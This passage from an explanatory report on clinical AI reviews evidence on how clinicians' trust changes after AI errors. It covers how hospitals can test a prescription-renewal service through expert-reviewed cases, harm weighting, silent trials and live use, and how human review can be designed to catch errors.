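The unsafe doses were extreme. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, reports that doctors in a pilot of the cases agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. The 83% therefore measures how often physicians stop errors that most of their colleagues would recognise. It does not indicate how often they would stop subtler errors, such as a missing potassium result.

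Festor and colleagues found that physicians changed their own prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's suggestion, so they had not dismissed the AI altogether. The physicians became more cautious when the advice was unsafe, and their requests for a second opinion rose from 40% before any advice to 57% afterwards. The researchers did not measure trust after each error, and they revealed only at the end that the advice was artificial.

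Eye-tracking suggests how clinicians check advice that looks wrong. Physicians in the simulation looked more at the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe, but no more at its explanations or at the patient's chart and monitor. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, analysed eye movements from the trial of 30 pharmacists and found that they did look back at the evidence. They looked at the filled bottle for a median of 1.30 seconds when the advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right, perhaps because the bottle was on the same screen as the advice. The physicians may also have been able to reject an extreme dose without investigating further.

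### What makes the loss larger or smaller

People seem to judge an error partly by its outcome. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) studied 75 adults, average age 23, who were not recruited as clinicians. Participants tried to identify which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and then gave a final answer. Bad recommendations lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points out of 100, while good ones raised it by 1.2 to 1.9.

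When participants initially chose the correct picture and the aid then recommended the other one, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer but by only 3.7 if they stuck with the right one, even though the aid had made the same mistake. Similarly, a wrong lisinopril renewal that a pharmacist catches will probably damage trust less than one that puts a patient in hospital, even if the software made the same error. None of these experiments could harm a real patient, so they give little idea of how far trust would fall after a serious injury.

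Missing a problem may also reduce trust more than raising a false alarm. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) analysed the trust ratings from the trial of 30 pharmacists. Trust fell more when the AI approved a wrong drug than when it rejected a right one. One pharmacist said they had lost less trust over false alarms because the AI "should be there as a cautionary tool". The difference was clear only among pharmacists who saw the certainty chart. The chart typically showed high certainty for the drugs the AI wrongly approved, and pharmacists may find an error harder to forgive when the AI appeared certain.

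This comparison is weak evidence because it includes only two missed problems per person. The larger 2026 experiment doesn't settle the question, because its breakdown by error type doesn't match its design. Each set of 100 bottles included 16 false alarms and 5 misses, so 50 pharmacists should have seen about 800 false alarms and 250 misses. For advice shown from the start, the results instead list 76 false alarms and 800 misses.

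That experiment does give a reason to be careful with AI that appears only when it disagrees. Trust changed by about 16 points after such an interruption, compared with 3 when the AI silently agreed. But the pharmacists were usually right, so the AI was wrong in most of its interruptions (837 of 1,031). The interruptions themselves may have annoyed people, but the high share of errors could account for much of the difference.

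Trust also depends on whether people find out about errors at all. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,511 members of the public online to predict whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. Participants could revise each prediction after seeing an AI's. Some participants, chosen at random, then learned the actual outcome.

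On average, this feedback made people follow the AI more. But when following it had made their prediction worse, they relied on it less for the next couple of predictions. People who received no feedback showed no clear drop. The share of cases where people moved away from the AI's advice also doubled with feedback, from 3.2% to 6.6%. This is closer to algorithm aversion than anything in the pharmacist trials, although the task was low-stakes and the participants were not experts.

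Feedback on prescription renewals is patchier than in any of these experiments. If the AI renews a prescription without a blood test the patient needed, the patient may come to no harm. The clinician may then never hear about the missed test, and would count the renewal as a success.

### A simple model of losing and regaining trust

A small model helps to show how the pattern of good and bad cases affects trust. Suppose trust, T, runs from 0 to 1 and changes after each case:

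- After a success: new trust = T + 0.05 × (1 − T)
- After a failure: new trust = 0.70 × T

In this example, each success closes 5% of the gap to full trust, and each failure removes 30% of current trust. Both percentages are invented, but the general idea is older. Yang and colleagues describe how Lee and Moray modelled trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant in 1992, using the previous level of trust, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred.

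If a clinician's trust in the AI starts at 0.80, one failure lowers it to 0.56. The next success raises it to 0.58, and it takes 16 successes in a row to return to 0.80.

The timing of an error also affects questionnaire results. Suppose two clinicians start with trust at 0.80, and each sees 19 successes and one failure. Trust ends at 0.83 for the first clinician, who sees the failure at the start, and at 0.65 for the second, who sees it at the end. A hospital that surveyed them right afterwards might conclude that the second was more sceptical of AI, even though both had seen the same number of errors.

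Over many cases, trust fluctuates around an average of (1 − p) ÷ (1 + 5p), where p is the share of cases in which the clinician sees the AI fail.

| Share of cases with a visible failure | Long-run average trust |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.94 |
| 2% | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.76 |
| 18% | 0.43 |

In the example service, a reviewer who learned of every error would have an average trust of 0.94. If drift doubled the errors from 20 to 40 a month, her average would fall only to 0.89. If she noticed half of the original 20 and counted the rest as successes, it would be 0.97. Even in a model that weights failures heavily, trust falls only slightly when a low error rate doubles, so waiting for clinicians to lose confidence would be a poor way to detect drift.

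Delegation could have the opposite effect. At A3, nobody shows the clinician the hundreds of renewals that went well, but a pharmacist may phone about one that didn't. If she hears only about failures, three of them lower her trust from 0.80 to 0.27, whatever the true error rate. An audit sample would also show her successes.

The model probably underestimates how well trust recovers. In the trial of 30 pharmacists, the AI's advice was wrong 18% of the time, and the table gives a long-run average trust of 0.43 for that error rate. The pharmacists' trust averaged about 70 out of 100 without the certainty chart and 77 with it, so they must have lost less trust per error, or regained it faster, than the model assumes. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, about three good recommendations offset a bad one when participants already knew the answer.

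The model also treats all failures alike, leaving out how severe the error was, how obvious it was, and whether the clinician would have made the same mistake. It cannot represent a physician who loses trust in the software's handling of lithium but not lisinopril, or one who hears about an error from a colleague. It predicts the clinician's trust but not what the clinician does with the next request.

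### Nurses' experience of failed alerts

Clinicians who lose trust in an AI tool can't always ignore it. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, said that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false positives. He said his colleagues have trouble trusting the alerts, but hospital policy requires staff to assess every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. The hospital's operator, Kaiser Permanente, replied that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its AI tools and that decisions remain with care teams.

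For about a year, nurses in a bone marrow transplant unit at UC Davis Health used BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs such as heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, one of the nurses, said its alerts didn't give enough detail about a change to act on, and she often followed them up and found nothing. She also said nurses noticed sooner than the device when the sickest patients were deteriorating. UC Davis Health decided not to adopt BioButton because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

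An alert can also cause trouble without being plainly wrong. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was caring for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had seen that she had a dialysis catheter and refused, because her failing kidneys might not cope with the extra fluid. A physician stepped in and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

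The article does not say whether the woman had sepsis, so the flag may have been correct. Hart objected to the treatment that followed. The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it.

These are a few nurses' recollections, so they can't show how common such experiences are, and Beebe is also a union representative who had questioned BioButton before its introduction. But they do show why a log of responses may be misleading. Mitchell's colleagues have to attend to every alert, so they would appear to rely on all of them. Their distrust might show up only in how quickly they responded or how carefully they looked.

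### Repairing trust, and when to leave it low

After an AI makes an error, a vendor or hospital might offer an explanation, an apology, performance figures or evidence of a fix. None of the clinical studies described here tested whether these responses restore trust, so the case for each one rests on indirect evidence and on what a clinician could learn from it about the next patient.

Explanations of the AI's reasoning seem to be a weak remedy. Ahn and colleagues found that these explanations had no reliable effect on how much people followed the AI, and the intensive-care physicians paid them no extra attention when the advice was unsafe. Both findings concern explanations given with the advice. Explaining an error after it happens could still help. For example, if the software had treated a missing potassium result as normal, knowing this would help clinicians find other patients at risk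 and decide which renewals to check by hand.

An apology might matter to the patient, or to a physician who had to phone the patient, but it gives no reason to expect the next renewal to be better unless something has changed.

Ahn and colleagues cite experiments that give some indirect support for publishing performance figures. In these experiments, people's trust responded both to the accuracy they were told about and to the accuracy they saw. But the figures need to match how the AI performs in use. Scientific American reports that many US hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model from the software company Epic, and that later evaluations found the model much less accurate than its marketing had suggested. Epic points to clinical studies in which the model improved outcomes, and says that a second version performs better. Nurses who remember the first version have reason to ask for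 local results before relying on the second.

Showing the AI's uncertainty may also raise trust. Pharmacists who saw the certainty chart trusted the AI more by the end of the session, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.04 in a test only for an increase). They also lost more trust when the AI was confidently wrong. This loss of trust could be useful if it prompts closer checking, but the trust analysis did not test this.

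A demonstrated fix is in principle the most convincing of these remedies, because it bears directly on future cases. For the potassium error, the vendor could rerun the original request and others with missing results, then test the corrected software on new requests. Clinicians may regain trust long before such testing has produced much evidence. In the model, trust returns to 0.80 after 16 successes, but 16 correct decisions in a row would not be surprising even from software that was wrong 15% of the time. Being 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% would require checking about 300 randomly chosen decisions and finding no errors.

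Restoring trust is also sometimes the wrong aim. The radiographers' trust in the AI started at around 4 out of 5, but the AI was right on 57% of examinations, so their trust should have fallen, and probably by more than it did.

How much an error should lower clinicians' trust depends on what they learn from it. If careful testing has already shown that the renewal service is wrong in about 1% of cases, they learn almost nothing about its reliability from one more error of a familiar kind. They learn much more from a first error after only ten cases. They also learn much more from an error of a new kind, such as the software treating a missing potassium result as normal, because the same fault could affect every patient on lisinopril. Clinicians would be right to stop depending on the service for that drug, and the hospital might need to suspend those renewals, until testing showed the fault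 was gone. They would have much less reason to stop using it for drugs whose renewal doesn't depend on a blood test.

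## Checking that the system's decisions fit clinical practice

A hospital has to decide what counts as a correct renewal before it can tell whether a fault is gone, or whether the renewal service was ever fit to use. Clinical alignment is too broad to test as a whole, but a hospital can split it into five checks, each specific enough for two reviewers to give the same decision the same mark.

| Check | Pass | Fail |
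|---|---|---|
| Guideline agreement | The AI renews lisinopril after finding a normal potassium result from within the period the guideline allows. | It renews although the last potassium test is three years old. |
| Local formulary and workflow | It orders a version on the formulary (the local list of approved drugs) and sends it to the patient's current pharmacy. | It orders a version the formulary excludes, and the patient leaves the pharmacy with nothing. |
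| Permitted scope | It passes a lithium request to a clinician because lithium is not on its list. | It renews the lithium because the record looks normal. |
| The patient's goals | It finds last week's note that the patient and her doctor agreed to stop the drug, and does not renew. | It renews because the medication list still shows the drug as active. |
| Escalation when information is missing | The potassium result fails to load, and the AI passes the request on with a note of what is missing. | It treats the missing result as normal and renews. |

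A decision can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, the lithium renewal fails the scope check even if every clinician in the practice would have approved it.

Agreement with guidelines is a poor measure of safety on its own. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI tool that advised clinicians in Kenyan primary care. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that study the AI's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet contained harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, most often inappropriate medicines. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice 59% of the time, although follow-up found no patient who had come to harm from it. The tool also did some good. According to the Agweyu study's abstract,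 risks in the clinician's original notes were gone after the AI's advice in 8.0% of encounters.

Developers seldom test all five. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* and concluded that evaluations favour technical scores over workflow, trust and safety. They cite an analysis of agentic AI evaluations, of which 83% covered technical correctness, 53% safety and governance, and 30% human factors. Hospitals will therefore probably have to do some of the testing themselves. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises them to judge whether a product suits their own patients and workflows, and to compare its performance in use with the vendor's figures.

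The escalation check may be the hardest for current AI to pass. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With a complete history, the AI models recognised in 5.2% of cases that they could not yet decide. This rose to only 13.8% when they had 20% of the information.

Missing information is in one respect easier to catch in prescription renewals than in headache cases, because a hospital can list the facts each drug requires and have ordinary software block the renewal if one is absent. But this software can't catch every gap. For example, a patient on lisinopril may have started taking ibuprofen bought at a supermarket. The combination can harm the kidneys, and nobody will know about it unless the service asks. The check also needs a limit on unnecessary escalation, because a service that escalated all 2,000 requests would always pass.

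A hospital can apply the five checks in four stages. It first tests the system on cases that experts have already reviewed, then weighs the errors by how much harm they could do, runs a silent trial, and finally allows limited live use.

### Expert-reviewed cases

For the renewal service, the hospital might take a few hundred past requests and have two clinicians decide each one separately, with a third settling disagreements. Some requests should be incomplete on purpose. Sivanathan and colleagues propose removing information systematically to test whether the AI detects the gaps. A tester could delete the potassium result from fifty sound lisinopril requests and count how many the AI still renews.

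*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes the NOHARM benchmark, which uses a much larger set of expert-reviewed cases and was updated in 2026. The cases are based on real questions that primary care physicians sent to specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect patients' identities. For each of 100 cases, three physicians rated possible actions, 4,249 in all, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. Each case also has ten variants, with changes that should not affect the right advice, and every model did worse on these. A renewal test could similarly add an old knee operation to the record and check that the lisinopril decision stays the same.

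In a study of 20 prominent language models and four specialist clinical tools, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm if someone followed the advice as written. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the AI left out something the patient needed. Sivanathan and colleagues quote an earlier version of the study, in which the highest rate of potential severe harm was 22.2% and omissions made up 76.6% of errors. The differences between the two versions do not show a trend, since the update covers newer models and a larger set of tasks.

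*IatroBench* (2026), another benchmark, also found more harm by omission than by doing the wrong thing. Across six models, average scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 for omission and were no higher than 0.61 for doing the wrong thing.

The NOHARM figure for omissions is probably somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues say that their automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. The finding still matters for renewals because omissions leave little trace. Reviewers who look only at the orders the AI sent will find a wrong dose, but they may overlook a blood test it should have requested and will miss a patient whose request it wrongly refused.

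Refusing a request can also harm patients. Wu and colleagues included an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. The closest equivalent in the renewal service is a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while a request waits.

One weakness of prepared cases is that a clinician has usually already found the relevant facts and written them down clearly. The cases also bypass the hospital's computer systems, so testing with them cannot detect faults such as the software misreading a laboratory's date format. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations of medical language models, only 5% of which used real patient data.

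### Weighing errors by harm

An error rate counts a late antihistamine renewal the same as a lisinopril renewal for a patient with dangerously high potassium. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* that checking should concentrate on the errors with the worst consequences. Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24.

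Suppose two versions of the renewal software each handle the same month of requests:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 18 + 16 = 34 |
| Version B | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 + 16 + 48 = 70 |

Version B makes half as many errors as the other version but has twice the weighted harm, so a hospital choosing between them by error rate would pick the more dangerous one.

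The exact weights are not well justified, however. Wu and colleagues chose them because they gave stable rankings of the models, and did not derive them from patient outcomes. A weighted total also lets a vendor offset one severe error by removing 24 mild ones. A separate limit on severe errors would be safer, because improvements elsewhere could not offset them.

Harm review covers only errors that somebody has found, and its ratings depend on judgement. The NOHARM ratings came mainly from specialists at academic hospitals and left out costs to the patient or the health system.

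### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the software handles the same requests as clinicians, who work as usual without seeing what it decides. This tests the software on the hospital's own records, including their gaps and contradictions.

*The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial of an AI that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the model's score for telling the two groups apart fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial. The researchers traced the drop to changes in the infants' ages, the image format and which kidney was affected. After they corrected these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

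Silent trials can also help a hospital choose an AI system's settings. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS team first ran its AI with the output hidden from radiologists, then used the results to configure the system and prepare the safety documents.

There is no standard way to run this kind of check. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 scoping review, cites work showing that researchers use different terms, report different things and have no formal guidance to follow. For the example service, reviewers should probably examine every request on which the AI and the clinician differed, plus a random sample of those on which the two agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

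A short trial can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects one request in 5,000, there is a 67% chance that it will not appear in a month of 2,000 requests. Since nobody acts on the output, a silent trial also cannot show how clinicians will respond to it or whether patients will do better. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for measuring something closely related to the patient outcome, but still calls for trials of the outcome itself. A silent trial also cannot reveal drift that begins after launch.

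Hiding the output also raises an ethical problem. In a study at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, an AI tool ran in the background for half the clinicians, who could not see its output. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, died. The tool had raised several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) says that those alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. A hospital planning a silent trial should decide beforehand who will review urgent findings and when that person must tell the clinician about them, even though doing so makes the comparison less reliable.

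### Why agreement with clinicians is not correctness

A silent trial usually produces an agreement rate, which is the share of requests on which the AI and the clinician made the same decision. A high rate can be misleading, because if both approve almost every request, they will agree most of the time whatever the requests contain.

Suppose the AI and a clinician each approve 90% of the 2,000 requests and agree on 91% of them.

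| | Clinician approves | Clinician does not |
|---|---|---|
| **AI approves** | 1,710 | 90 |
| **AI does not** | 90 | 110 |

If they decided independently, both would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of requests and both would hold back 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

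Although the AI and the clinician agreed on 91% of requests, their kappa is only halfway between 0 (no better than chance) and 1 (perfect agreement). This matters because, as the table shows, the AI approved 90 of the 200 requests (45%) that the clinician held back.

Kappa depends on approval rates as well as on agreement. If the AI and the clinician each approved half of the requests and still agreed on 91%, kappa would be 0.82, so comparing kappas between clinics with very different approval rates is risky. Kappa also counts every disagreement equally, however dangerous, so a hospital still needs the harm weights.

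Neither figure shows whether the AI or the clinician was right. In the example service, the AI is wrong on 20 requests, so it can be wrong in at most 20 of the 180 disagreements. In the other 160 or more, the clinician was wrong or both decisions were acceptable. A request also counts as an agreement if the AI and the clinician both overlooked the same high potassium result.

Scoring a system by its agreement with clinicians can penalise better decisions. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write plans for NOHARM cases. The physicians did better with AI assistance than without it, but still scored below leading AI models working alone. Those models would have had to give worse advice, by the specialists' standard, to match the physicians more closely.

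A more useful comparison is with how often clinicians agree with each other. If two clinicians decided the same renewals independently and their kappa was also 0.5, the AI would disagree with a clinician about as much as a colleague does. If their kappa was 0.8, the AI would disagree clearly more than a colleague does. The hospital should still review the cases where the AI and clinicians disagree, since colleagues may differ over borderline cases while the AI misses something obvious.

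Clinicians can disagree a great deal about whether a colleague has made an error. In the Penda study by Korom and colleagues, two physicians independently reviewed each of 1,387 visits. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.22 and 0.29, depending on the type of error. The AI model GPT-4.1 also reviewed the visits. On errors in history-taking, its kappa with physicians was 0.28, slightly higher than the 0.26 between physicians.

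When individual physicians vary a lot, any rater who stays close to their average will tend to agree with each of them more than they agree with one another. Such a rater would also make the errors the physicians have in common, so GPT-4.1's higher agreement does not make it the better judge.

Reviewers seem to agree more when questions are more specific. When Wu and colleagues asked physicians whether an answer contained a particular action, the kappa for agreement between physicians was 0.78. This supports asking reviewers "Was there a potassium result within the allowed period?" instead of "Was this a good renewal?"

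An agreement rate also depends on which cases it includes. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an autonomous primary care system in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters. That figure covered only cases in which the AI was sufficiently confident, and agreement in the excluded cases was 87.0%. Excluding uncertain cases is reasonable if the system would pass them to a clinician in actual use, but the vendor should then also report how many were excluded. The same applies to agreement rates from Utah's renewal pilot.

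### Limited live use: the Penda Health study

Live use tests whether the system works under the pressures of a clinic. In the Penda study, for example, a tool called AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the electronic record as clinicians filled it in. The tool only advised clinicians, however, which puts it at A1. A green mark meant no concern, a yellow mark offered optional advice, and a red mark required the clinician to read and acknowledge a warning before continuing.

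Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579. Independent physicians, who did not know which group each visit belonged to, rated the records of 5,666 randomly sampled visits.

The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians who had the tool, in the first month and from 1 March, when Penda began working to get clinicians to use it.

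| Type of error | Opening month | From 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Investigations | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The 13% is a relative reduction. Going by the paper's other figures, the share of visits with a treatment error fell from roughly 57% to 49%.

In the first month, clinicians left red warnings unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate at which warnings would have remained in the group that couldn't see them. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to explain the tool and coach clinicians, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

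Coaching may be only part of the reason for the improvement. During the first month, Penda also changed the AI's instructions and fixed a delay that had appeared only when many clinicians used the tool at once. Clinicians also had more practice by March. Testing before launch had not revealed the delay, which is a good argument for limited live use.

Penda also had to adapt the tool to local practice by stopping it from recommending tests its clinics could not perform. Clinicians still wanted the tool's advice to better match Kenyan guidelines and the drugs available locally. One clinician complained of getting a red warning for prescribing an injection, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

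Rewarding clinicians for clearing warnings risks over-reliance, because it encourages them to accept bad advice along with good. The physicians who rated the visits saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better documentation. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

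A later randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics followed patients more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), found that treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly.

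The tool improved what clinicians wrote, but there is still no good evidence that it improved patients' health. A modest benefit remains possible. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. It was also too small to detect rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues mention simulations suggesting that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. At 2,000 requests a month, the example service would need over four years to handle that many requests.

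The trial also had experts review the advice itself, and they rated 42 of 1,000 red warnings as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. That rate may be tolerable when a clinician can ignore the warning, but at A3 the same advice would take effect.

Evidence on medicines in particular is limited. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a review that found it unclear whether AI reduces medication-related harm in practice.

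### Alignment Plausibility: checking how the system was made

All four stages test what the system does. In July 2026 Williams, Zannone and Mateen, in *Alignment Plausibility*, proposed that developers should also have to show why anyone should expect it to behave well. They compare this with biological plausibility, the evidence that a treatment or test works through a known mechanism. Their proposal has three levels, modelled on professional codes, clinical training and supervision:

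- **Value specification:** the developer writes down the clinical values the system should follow, in enough detail to guide its behaviour.
- **Training:** the developer shows that training instilled those values.
- **Oversight:** someone watches the system in use for drift and slow-building harm, and can require changes.

For the renewal service, the written values might state that a short delay is better than renewing lisinopril without a potassium result. Evidence about training might show that the developer rewarded the AI for handing off incomplete requests as well as for completing renewals. Oversight would include auditing a sample of the AI's decisions and making someone responsible for acting on the findings.

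Williams and colleagues suggest the standard for health AI generally, but they developed it around psychological care, and their worked example is a fictional therapy chatbot. A chatbot can make someone dependent on it over months without sending any message that a filter would catch, so they argue that outside controls are not enough and that the system itself must be trustworthy. A prescription renewal, by contrast, is a single act that ordinary software can block, so the hospital doesn't need to trust the AI's values to keep it from renewing lithium. The hospital may need that trust for subtler tasks, such as noticing that a patient wants fewer medicines.

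The proposal describes the science of measuring alignment as far less mature than the physiology behind biological plausibility, and it leaves the choice of measures largely to developers. A developer could therefore present a persuasive account of a system that still misreads laboratory results. The proposal is most useful as an addition to testing, mainly because written values give clinicians something specific to dispute.

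### When current practice is wrong

Every check that uses clinicians as the standard is open to the objection that a system matching current practice will copy its mistakes. If the clinics in the example routinely renewed lisinopril without a recent potassium test, an AI that did the same would have an excellent agreement rate, while one that held those requests back would appear to be failing.

The objection is serious. Reviewing physicians judged that clinicians at Penda working without AI made treatment errors in more than half of visits. Even specialists' advice may need correction before it can serve as a standard. When Wu and colleagues built NOHARM, reviewers made minor changes to the original recommendations or added missing details in 61% of cases. Williams and colleagues point to a healthcare algorithm that used past spending as a measure of need and so reproduced racial bias.

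Patients' reactions are not a safe substitute either. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients may have judged the visit by whether they got the medicine they expected.

A better test uses evidence that doesn't depend on the clinician's original decision. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), physicians at two Nigerian clinics examined and treated the same patients as the health workers whose plans they were judging. The physicians did not know which plans had AI help, and laboratory tests for common conditions were a further check. For renewals, reviewers could judge each disagreement without knowing which decision was the AI's, then record whether the AI was wrong, the clinician was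 wrong or both decisions were acceptable. A sample of patients could also have a new potassium test.

But a stricter standard has drawbacks. Penda's AI at first raised red warnings whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. Korom and colleagues thought the warnings reasonable, but Penda relaxed them because following them all would have changed clinicians' work too much. The lisinopril service could face the same choice. If a third of patients on the drug had no recent potassium test, a service that followed the guideline would send all of those patients' requests to clinicians, who might start approving them unread. The hospital would do better to arrange the overdue tests before launch than to set the AI to disregard missing tests.

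## Designing human review that catches errors

Passing a request to a clinician protects the patient only if the clinician notices what is wrong with it. Reviewers in Choudhury and colleagues' pilot accepted half of the wrong advice they saw, so a hospital can't assume that reviewers will catch errors. The hospital can change which requests reviewers see, what they see first, how long they have and how they practise. The evidence on most of these choices is limited, and some of it conflicts.

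### The case for approving every decision, and the BMJ's objection

A physician may remember that a patient wanted to come off lisinopril, even though nobody wrote it down. According to *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a 2026 guide for hospital doctors, language models can produce plausible errors and may miss context that clinicians weigh subconsciously. The guide therefore describes human review as the best way to protect patients and keep doctors' reasoning sharp. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". In Europe, oversight of high-risk systems is also a legal duty. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, explains that the people responsible need the authority and technical means to adapt the system or switch it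 off.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, May 2026) calls clinician approval a flawed solution. It describes a clinician who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's assessment could lead to unnecessary and harmful care, but overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the AI turns out to be right.

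Toro-Tobon and colleagues object more broadly that approval is a reliable safeguard only if clinicians who are already short of time and attention can both care for patients and find errors in a complex system whose workings they can't see. The group thinks this assumption is fragile, and that relying on it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warned against depending on clinicians' watchfulness. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that review often becomes cursory, symbolic approval. AHRQ adds that people monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails, and that clinicians may review AI output less carefully to get the promised time savings. If properly checking a renewal request takes three minutes, checking 2,000 requests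 a month takes 100 hours. A clinic that bought the software to save those hours can't spend them on review.

A reviewer's approval can't guarantee safety, but requiring it may still be worthwhile. A reviewer who catches only half of the example service's 20 monthly errors still stops ten of them.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes what a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. A physician who has ten minutes to review sixty renewals has ten seconds for each, which is too little however well she understands the software.

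Narrower tasks would help clinicians catch errors. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes legal scholar Nicholson Price's proposal that regulators and hospitals give clinicians clear, limited roles in oversight. A physician can confirm in a minute that a potassium result is recent and normal, but making sure the AI is right could take as long as doing the renewal herself.

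The thyroid example also suggests making it easier to reject a request. If approving takes one click but rejecting takes a note and a phone call, tired reviewers will tend to approve. A hospital could let reviewers send a doubtful request to a colleague with one click.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's decision first may look for reasons to agree with it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests having the clinician and the AI each record a judgement before either sees the other's, though this hypothesis still needs testing. A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis may also steer the AI towards it and then treat the AI's answer as confirmation.

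Committing to an answer first may also make clinicians less willing to change it. The endoscopists in Roser and colleagues' study mostly kept their initial wrong answers when the AI was right. But the study did not compare different orders, so it can't show whether they would have accepted the AI's answer more often if they had seen it first.

Having the physician decide first also uses up most of the time the software saves, because the physician has to work through every request. A quicker version would hide only the AI's conclusion. The screen could show the last potassium result, its date and any new medicines, ask the physician to confirm that they are acceptable, and only then reveal whether the AI recommends renewal. This design is reasonable to try in a simulation, but its effect on renewals is unknown.

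### Explanations and confidence scores

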